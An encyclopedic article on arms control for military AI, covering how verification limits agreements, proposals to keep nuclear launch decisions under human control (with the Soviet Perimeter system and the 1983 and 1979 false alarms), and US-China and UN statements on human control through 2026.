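# International agreements on military AI: nuclear launch, autonomous weapons and attacks on infrastructure

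## How arms agreements are defined and checked

International agreements on military AI are commitments between states to restrict how their armed forces use artificial intelligence. They are a form of arms control, in which states agree to limit how they develop, build, field or use weapons. Some proposals would restrict only particular military uses of AI, not its development: letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, letting weapons choose and attack people on their own, and attacking the systems that keep civilians alive. A common argument for these narrow restrictions is that states could define and verify them more easily than a halt to AI development. Whether they could depends on exactly what each restriction forbids and how much of a violation a rival could see.

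### Three restrictions and a general pause

A restriction on nuclear launch would require a person, not a computer program, to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn of attack and carry out or prevent nuclear use. The restriction alone would not keep AI out of the rest of that system, such as the software that analyses warning data.

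A restriction on autonomous weapons would cover weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some proposals would ban certain of these weapons. Others would require human control, meaning that a person makes or supervises a decision. States disagree about what human control means in practice. It could mean approving every target, watching with the power to stop an attack, or only setting the area and time in which the weapon may operate.

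A restriction on infrastructure attacks would forbid states from attacking power, water, hospitals, communications and other critical systems that civilians depend on. An attack could be a missile strike or an intrusion into a computer network. AI is one possible means of attack, but the rule would apply whether or not the attacker used it.

A general pause would halt or cap the development of more capable AI, whatever its use. It would bind companies and civilian laboratories as well as armed forces, and checking compliance would probably require monitoring the computing hardware used to train AI.

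### Forms of agreement

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. A political declaration is a public commitment without legal force. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by June 2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Another is the 2024 Lima statement by the United States and China on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or an advance notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

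According to the American account, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures can also be treaties. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* lists the 1963 Hotline Agreement and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement among the Cold War treaties that promoted stability.

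Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and concluded that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second, but they have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 that restricts exports of technology for chemical and biological weapons. The conclusion is uncertain because the cases differ widely and states may reserve treaties for the restraints that are hardest to keep. Scharre and Lamberth attribute continued compliance mainly to reciprocity. A state holds back because it expects its rival to respond in kind, which requires knowing what the rival is doing.

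### Tools of verification

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. The least demanding tool is national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it can use without the other side's help. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on them for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of the 1970s. Declarations are reports in which a state lists its own weapons, facilities or activities. They prove little alone, and if military AI agreements relied only on them, every state could rate its own compliance as excellent (Uppsala University, 2026). They become useful when inspectors can check sites against them, because finding a weapon that is missing from the list is then enough to show a violation. Inspections, the most demanding tool, let foreign or international officials visit sites and examine equipment.

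Most experience with formally verifying arms agreements comes from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other areas since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The nuclear record is an uncertain guide to AI because nuclear weapons require scarce material and large plants, while software does not.

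### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom limit their weapons because the access needed to check compliance would also show the other side where and how to attack. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare, since a state could prove its good faith by opening its territory to its rival. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat.

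Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of obtaining a new weapon. If it succeeds, everyone learns of the weapon at once. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Writing *G* for what the weapon would gain the cheater, compared with what it would have after punishment, the condition for an agreement that it will not secretly break is:

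*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the total that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *δ* is the discount factor for future periods. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. For example, with invented values of 0.95 for *δ*, 0.1 for both *λ* and *k*, and 2 for *S*, a gain of 5 from cheating requires a detection chance of about 11 percent per period, while a gain of 10 requires about 39 percent.

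If the watching state's own intelligence makes it likely enough that cheating will be detected, inspectors are unnecessary. Otherwise, the inspected state can raise the odds of detection by opening up, but each step may also improve its rival's prospects in a war. This sets a maximum on openness as well as the minimum needed for detection, and no agreement will work if the minimum exceeds the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

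Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a stark example of how arms inspections can also expose a government's vulnerabilities. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Britain faced a milder form of the problem between the world wars, when the Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

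Coe and Vaynman's cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries, but they come from only three historical settings, and other causes were surely at work. Domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make agreement possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Better sensors may not resolve the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a technology that improves monitoring may also improve espionage.

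### Four questions for any restriction

This research suggests asking four questions about every proposed limit: how clear its definition is, what evidence a violation would leave, what compliance checks would reveal, and what a state would gain by cheating.

Scharre and Lamberth find that flat prohibitions such as "no gas" work better than rules full of conditions, because each side knows what the other expects. The 1899 Hague Declarations covered gas-filled projectiles but not gas in canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War. For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining a weapon by its intended effect, since technical details change. They regard "no AI" as hopeless, comparable to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", but expect that states could single out particular uses of AI, as they did with industrial products such as submarines,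 aircraft and exploding bullets.

How much evidence a violation leaves depends largely on how much the military and civilian versions of a technology differ. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call this difference distinguishability and judge it by physical features, how the technology is developed, how it is deployed, and how quickly a state could convert civilian equipment to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo vessel lacks, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones.

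What checks reveal depends on integration, Vaynman and Volpe's term for how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many weapons outside the agreement, and about commercial secrets too. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by these two properties, splitting some by period to make 29 cases:

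| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements possible, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

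Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall in the same cell, because the signs of military use would be in source code that states will not show one another. This is the strongest argument against being too optimistic about narrow restrictions, though it treats AI as a single technology. A rule about one use of AI could fall outside the dead zone if that use left evidence outside the code.

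The gain from cheating depends on how quickly a violation brings an advantage and how much it shifts the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman compare a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons with a limit of zero. A few hidden warheads matter far more under a limit of zero, so a total ban needs closer monitoring. This complicates the advice to prefer flat prohibitions, because the limit that is easiest to define can also be the one a state gains most by breaking.

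In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) asks why states mostly limit weapons that at least one side already has. A state with a lead keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, but because its rivals are secretive too, it cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Early limits therefore appeal only to a leading state that is unusually far-sighted and suspects its advantage will be brief. Canfil supports this with data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and with two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026) on a related obstacle, which is that states want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology.

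### Counting silos and checking software

Suppose one agreement caps the number of silos for intercontinental missiles, and another bans missiles from carrying software that picks its own targets in flight.

A missile silo is easy to define and hard to hide. It is a large, fixed structure that takes time to build, and a satellite can photograph it without anyone entering the country or learning much about the missile inside. A country with hundreds of silos would also gain little by secretly building one more. Satellites can't count the warheads inside silos, but counting silos was good enough for SALT I.

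Satellite monitoring was not good enough in 1964, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze and failed to agree. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes that made military missiles easier to tell apart from space launchers. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators demanded inspections of both, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. The two explanations are compatible, but the difference matters for AI because better sensors will not help if there are no external signs to detect.

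Limits on targeting software would be hard to verify, because two missiles can look identical and behave differently. An inspector would have to read the code, confirm that the missile really runs it, and have some assurance that nobody would replace it after the visit. Reading the code would also reveal what the missile's sensors recognise, and so how to deceive them. Cheating would be quick, because a single update could alter a thousand missiles.

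The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty suggests how checks on military software would have to work. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators settled on narrower access, with a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. A software check would likewise have to show whether a system complied without revealing anything else, and the result would have to stay valid after the inspectors left.

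### Limits on possession, design and use

A limit on possession controls whether a state may have a weapon, or how many it may have. The evidence is the weapon itself and the factories and bases that support it. This evidence lasts, so others can look for it repeatedly in peacetime and may find it before anyone is harmed. A general pause is closest to this type because it restricts which AI systems may exist.

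A design limit allows a weapon but restricts its features. Some features are visible from outside, such as the size of warships and the calibre of their guns, which the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped. Spies could check both well enough, although they missed small excesses in tonnage. Other features can be checked only by opening the weapon or watching a test, and a rule that a weapon must not select its own targets often concerns a feature of this kind.

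A limit on use restricts what a state does with a weapon, not the weapon itself. The evidence of a violation is its effects, such as a wrecked power station, a disabled network or casualties. The other side can often see these without inspecting an arsenal, which is why Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing the dead zone should regulate behaviour and not capabilities. They acknowledge that a response can then come only after the damage. The effects may also not be enough to establish a violation. Attribution, meaning establishing who carried out an attack, may be difficult after a cyberattack, and a crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

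Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have mostly lasted, while rules limiting which targets submarines and bombers could attack collapsed in wartime. Vaynman and Volpe focus on what states can detect, whereas Scharre and Lamberth focus on which limits states will accept under pressure. A state may still decide that a violation is worth committing even if everyone can see it, and a ban on infrastructure attacks faces this problem. A rule on nuclear launch has a different problem, because it governs a decision that states hope never to make, and evidence that a machine had made it would come only after the missiles had left.

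## Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons human

A rule that keeps the launch decision with people therefore has to govern the steps that lead up to it. Computers are already part of nearly all of those steps. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI is just another way of programming a computer, so armed forces could use it almost anywhere in the nuclear system.

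### The steps of a launch decision

In every known arrangement, according to Lin, a national leader orders the use of nuclear weapons and a chain of people passes the order down to the launchers. The public does not know how any particular state uses AI along the way. Details differ between countries, but the response to an apparent missile attack runs roughly as follows:

1. Sensors: Infrared satellites pick up the heat of missile engines, and ground radars track the warheads some minutes later. AI could separate missile plumes from fires, sunlight and other clutter.
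2. Warning assessment: Officers compare the sensors and judge whether an attack is under way. AI could merge the data and put a probability on it.
3. Advice to the leader: Commanders explain what seems to be coming, how much time is left and what responses are available. AI could rank the responses or predict how the enemy would react to each.
4. Authorisation: The leader chooses a response and proves his or her identity with a code. A program could issue the order instead, for example when sensor readings met preset conditions.
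5. Transmission: Command centres send the order to launch crews as a coded message. AI could route it around damaged links or check that it is genuine.
6. Release: Crews confirm the code and launch. For American land-based missiles, officers in an underground control centre must turn their switches together. Software could take the crew's place.

An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may arrive in ten to fifteen minutes. Detecting and assessing the attack takes part of that time, so a leader who wants to launch on warning, before the warheads land, may have less than ten minutes to decide. One who is prepared to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards has much longer. Lin therefore argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's forces and doctrine. Missiles in fixed silos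 create pressure to launch quickly because an attacker can destroy them, while a leader can wait to use those on submarines at sea.

### A narrow ban and a wider limit

A narrow ban would cover only the authorisation of a launch. No program could issue a launch order or replace the person who does. The ban would also have to cover software that generated a valid order during transmission, or fired a missile without one, because either would have the same effect as a program issuing the order. It would not restrict software used for sensors, warning or advice.

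A ban on AI launch decisions could miss some automated systems, depending on how it defines AI. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) uses "AI" for systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, the ban would permit a simple program that launched missiles whenever two sensors were triggered. Requiring a person to act avoids this problem because the requirement applies however the software works. But a leader could still sign a launch order in advance, to take effect if sensors later registered certain conditions. A person would then have made a decision, but about a hypothetical attack and without knowing the facts on the day.

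A wider limit would also restrict AI in warning and advice. The case for it is that a person can hold the final decision and still contribute nothing. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop", but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which also lack a firm definition but at least direct attention to what the person is supposed to do.

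A wider limit would also forbid some uses of software that make nuclear war less likely. For example, software that resolved conflicting signals faster could expose a false alarm sooner. Lin suggests judging how risky a use is by asking, among other things, whether people have time to review the output, can compare it with a known right answer, and can carry on if the software fails. By these tests, planning targets in peacetime is much less risky than reading an enemy's intentions during a crisis. Lin offers the tests as guidance for governments setting their own limits. They would make poor treaty terms because each is a matter of degree.

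Even a broad limit on AI in nuclear command would not cover some dangerous uses. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war. If the other side also relied on those satellites for its nuclear forces, it could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came close to automating launch authorisation. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. It was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership or cut it off from its forces.

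Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it. By his account, the system was normally dormant, and the high command had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored sensors for the shock, light and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it registered explosions and the links had failed, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders directly to the surviving missiles.

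In that version, detecting the attack, testing the links, transferring authority and transmitting the order were all automatic. People switched the system on, and officers in the bunker decided whether to launch. Yarynich said Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. But accounts conflict on whether Perimeter had a fully automatic mode. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

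Perimeter as Yarynich described it would comply with a rule that only requires a person to decide, but the officers in the bunker would have known little beyond the sensor readings and that communications had gone silent. Perimeter was also an automatic system long before modern machine learning, which is a good reason to define the narrow ban by the human act rather than the technology.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who could count on retaliation had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and could switch the system on and wait. If he was right, automating some steps of the chain can relieve pressure on the people at other steps. But the benefit depended on the sensors and the communications test both working during a crisis, which no one could fully verify in advance.

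### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radars showed nothing in the following minutes. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

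Petrov assessed warnings and could not have launched anything himself, and the people above him might well have waited for radar confirmation. But his case shows why the narrow ban may not cover enough. If a program had done his job, Soviet leaders would still have had the power to decide whether to launch, and they would have received a high-confidence report of an attack.

In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer, and the displays falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic tape contains the same data an attack would produce. American officers dismissed the alarm after checking directly with the radar and satellite sites, which had detected nothing. An AI with its own connection to those sites might have dismissed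 it too, so Lin's argument is strongest for an AI that receives only data that has passed through the faulty computer.

### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alarms

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how. Assume, purely for illustration, that:

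- the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million;
- the system detects 99.9 percent of real attacks;
- it raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

The probability that an alarm is real is then:

*P*(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099

That is about 1 percent. Over a million days, the system would on average detect one real attack and raise 100 false alarms, even though it would be right on 99.99 percent of days.

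The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If the daily chance of attack rises to one in a thousand during a severe crisis, the same alarm is about 91 percent likely to be real. That chance is a judgement about what a rival government intends. Satellites and radar don't measure it, and software has almost no data to learn it from. Mennesson and Harjani warn that the same shortage of data affects nuclear warning in general, so a model may do well in simulations and still fail in a real crisis.

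A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent. If a radar with the same error rates confirms the satellite's alarm in the original peacetime example, the probability of a real attack rises from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. If one fault can affect both sensors, the confirmation is much weaker evidence. Merging all the data in a single AI system could create this problem by turning two independent checks into one. Petrov had a separate radar network, and he also had a reason from outside the data to doubt that the United States would start a war with five missiles.

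A national leader may have only a few minutes to judge a warning of nuclear attack. If told that the warning system is right 99.99 percent of the time, the leader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the attack is 99.99 percent certain. People also tend to defer to computers even when they have grounds for doubt, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with the help of an imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid were more likely to miss events that it failed to flag, and many followed its wrong instructions even though their other instruments contradicted it. Generals may behave differently from students, but they would have more to lose by ignoring a correct warning, and no time to investigate.

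Petrov is a counterexample, but he had reason to distrust the computer he overruled. An officer whose software had given no false alarms in twenty years would find it much harder to overrule, and the system in the example above could easily go that long between errors. In practice, the person might only approve the system's output.

### What states have promised

Commitments by nuclear-armed states differ in wording and in the steps of the launch process they cover. Most date from 2022, and Lin compares several of them. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 added a statement of policy to law.

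| Commitment | What it promises | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Authorisation, transmission and release; probably parts of warning and advice |
| UK Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times | Authorisation; the rest is unclear |
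| Joint US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement for the same critical actions as in the US review | The same as the US review |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decisions | Mainly transmission and release |
| US–China statement in Lima, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Authorisation |

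The word "informing" extends the American, British and French commitments to the information on which a leader acts, though how far they extend is uncertain. Lin notes that nobody has settled whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. An official could argue that an automated warning system is acceptable as long as an officer watches the screen.

Russia has made no comparable promise about AI. Its published nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, which implies human authorisation, but it does not address what software may do before or after that decision. China's clearest commitment, made in Lima, is narrower than the Western ones because it does not mention the information that leads to the decision.

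Perry World House observes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that would launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The 2022 documents are statements of policy, which a later government can change unilaterally. The American statute can be changed only by an act of Congress, but other countries have no right to enforce it.

### The United Nations resolution

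In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. Mennesson and Harjani report that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted against it, and that China, India and Pakistan abstained. The First Committee, where member states debate disarmament, had earlier approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

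The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI-enabled systems will not by themselves initiate decisions on nuclear use, and invites those states to describe, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they carry out the policies. The resolution is not legally binding and does not define human control. Mexico, which drafted it, stressed in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that it created no new mechanism or process.

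Russia called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and said that the discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The lack of agreed definitions is some reason to oppose a wider limit, but a weaker reason to oppose a narrow ban, since governments can require a person to authorise a launch without first agreeing on what AI is.

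The United Kingdom, the United States and France gave their reasons jointly, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). According to Mennesson and Harjani, they objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasons were similar. The preamble mentions benefits for verifying disarmament but, as they complained, none for command systems. This objection helps explain why the three governments voted against a text whose preamble quotes their own commitments approvingly. They accept human control of decisions, but want to keep using AI in the systems around those decisions. Mennesson and Harjani also suspect that nuclear-armed states did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their conduct.

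Pakistan objected that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems, and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and how much they disclose. Some states without nuclear weapons also objected. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said that it had abstained because the text should have balanced risks against opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more detail on what human control requires in the nuclear field, and thought that some phrases confused general computer faults with faults specific to AI. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over nuclear-armed states that rejected it anyway.

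The Assembly placed the subject on its agenda for 2026. India moved somewhat closer to the resolution that year, at least in its rhetoric. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, expresses the same conviction that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions. The five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a chance to bring in the five nuclear-armed states that belong to the treaty, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus and adopted nothing on AI, even though the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

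### What outsiders could check

Lin concludes that a limit on AI in nuclear command would be fundamentally unverifiable. Such a limit would face the same obstacles as one on a missile's targeting software, and a determined government could also disguise what its code was for. This conclusion is convincing for a broad limit, but if the ban were narrow, other states could look for evidence outside the code, although none of it would be conclusive.

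Published doctrine is the easiest thing to check. It shows only what a government is willing to say, but changes to it are informative. If a future American review dropped the promise of human involvement, other governments would notice and ask why.

Others would learn more from written procedures. A state could disclose how many people must act before a launch and what each of them does, without disclosing any codes. It could also show inspectors a physical switch that software can't operate. The inspectors would then know that one route to a launch required a person, but not whether there was another route that didn't. Perimeter was such a second route, and it became widely known in the West only in 1993, eight years after it entered service, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it.

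Rivals can get some evidence of automation from a state's exercises by watching them with satellites and listening to radio traffic. Orders that regularly followed simulated warnings within seconds would suggest automation. The absence of such a pattern would prove little, since a state could run its exercises by hand and keep an automatic mode for war. Rivals can also misread what they see. In a 1984 test of Perimeter, a command rocket transmitted the order that launched a missile from a distant site. An observer could have tracked both flights without learning whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

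Contact between the people who operate warning systems may be more useful than any of these. Over the New Year of 2000, when many feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched American missile-warning data together in Colorado. They could help prevent a false alarm from either side's computers without examining each other's software. Later in 2000, the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.

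Similar exchanges could cover AI. Perry World House notes that AI standards and testing practices are partly public because the technology is developed commercially, so governments could cite them in an agreement more easily than they could cite classified programmes. Two states might, for example, agree to test their warning software on reconstructions of the 1979 and 1983 alarms. Neither could be sure that the other had tested honestly, but both would have reason to want the tests done. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

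### Whether the pledge needs checking

A common defence of an unverified pledge is that no leader wants to break it. A president gains little from giving a program the power to start a nuclear war, and risks losing control of the country's most important decision. If that is so, the difficulty of verification hardly matters. Coe and Vaynman's model leads to the same conclusion. With the invented values used earlier for their condition, a state would comply even if its rival had no chance of catching a failed attempt, as long as success was worth less than about 3. But the model assumes that everyone learns of a successful violation at once, which need not be true of secret software.

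Lin says that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in 2019, in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles left a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an AI system, with predetermined responses, that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct American forces. Few people endorsed the idea, but its reasoning is the main reply to the claim that nobody wants to cheat. The wish to keep the decision human depends on having time to make it, and warning times are shrinking. Soviet leaders worked on Perimeter partly because they feared a sudden strike on Moscow, including one by American missiles in Europe that could arrive within minutes.

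AI outside nuclear command can add to the pressure. Lin notes that if a rival used AI to find a country's submarines, forces that could once wait out an attack would become vulnerable to a first strike. The country might then move towards launching on warning. A pledge to keep launch authorisation human would not restrict the rival's search for submarines, even though that search would weaken the country's incentive to keep the pledge.

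Such pressure is more likely to leave people with the formal decision while software takes over more of the work before it. Much of this is happening openly. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI had become integral to the command's mission for analysing large streams of data. Kimball fears that the resulting speed will erode human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them. The commander's statement does not show that AI is assessing missile warnings, but it does show why a wider limit would require states to give up something they value.

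### The four questions

The two versions of the rule differ greatly on the four questions. The narrow ban is easier to define but hardly easier to verify, and it depends mostly on states not much wanting to break it.

| | Ban on automated authorisation | Limit on AI in warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| **How clear is the definition?** | Fairly clear if it requires a person to act at the time; orders signed in advance are the main gap | Unclear, because the person's contribution is a matter of degree |
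| **What trace does a violation leave?** | Almost none before a launch, apart from hints in doctrine and exercises | Some public statements and contracts, but little that shows how officers use the software |
| **What do checks reveal?** | Little if they stop at doctrine and procedures; a search for hidden launch routes would expose the links an attacker would cut | What the sensors can detect and how to deceive them |
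| **What does a cheater gain?** | Little in normal times; more if it fears losing its leaders or missiles within minutes | Faster and perhaps better warning, which several states already want |

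## The US-China statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

The Lima statement of 2024 was the first joint commitment by the United States and China to limit a military use of AI. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, an American official described a wider commitment that covered all "major military actions". Experts from the two countries had been discussing such limits unofficially since 2019.

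### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial, or "track two", dialogue on AI and national security. The participants are scholars, former officials and retired officers. They can't commit their governments, but they can test ideas that serving officials could not raise without seeming to make an offer.

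Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, headed the two institutions at the time. In *Together, the U.S. and China Can Reduce the Risks from AI* (2020), they reported that their teams had discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how closely people should supervise such weapons.

The dialogue also produced a shared glossary of AI terms, because the two governments use some of the same words differently. Pentagon policy classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets once activated. China's 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons used a much narrower description, which included having no human control throughout the mission and being impossible to stop once started. A drone that selects its own targets but can be recalled would be autonomous under the American definition but probably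 not under the Chinese one. A glossary can reveal such a difference before it causes a dispute, but it can't show which meaning a president intended.

It is hard to tell how much the dialogue influenced official policy, because American officials were also pressing China directly and already had the Western nuclear pledges of 2022 as a model.

### The Lima statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. That month Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledges on human control of nuclear weapons. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

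Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the US government's summary of the meeting, as Lonergan notes. China's official summary included the same point. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI, a far vaguer promise.

Both governments published the nuclear commitment, so neither can easily deny having made it. But they did not define human control, set up any way to check compliance or announce changes to their forces.

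At the time, the United States and China probably did not want to go much further than their Lima statement. Neither supported the UN resolution of December 2025, which contained much the same principle but also asked nuclear-armed states to publish their policies.

### The White House summit of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi first discussed AI safety in detail at their September 2026 summit in Washington. Shortly before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the two leading AI powers.

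The two governments then described the outcome differently, the United States in terms of new institutions and China in terms of a principle and a conversation already under way. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, according to which the countries had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. In the passage Lonergan quotes from the Chinese account, the countries "can continue" their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and AI "must be kept under human control".

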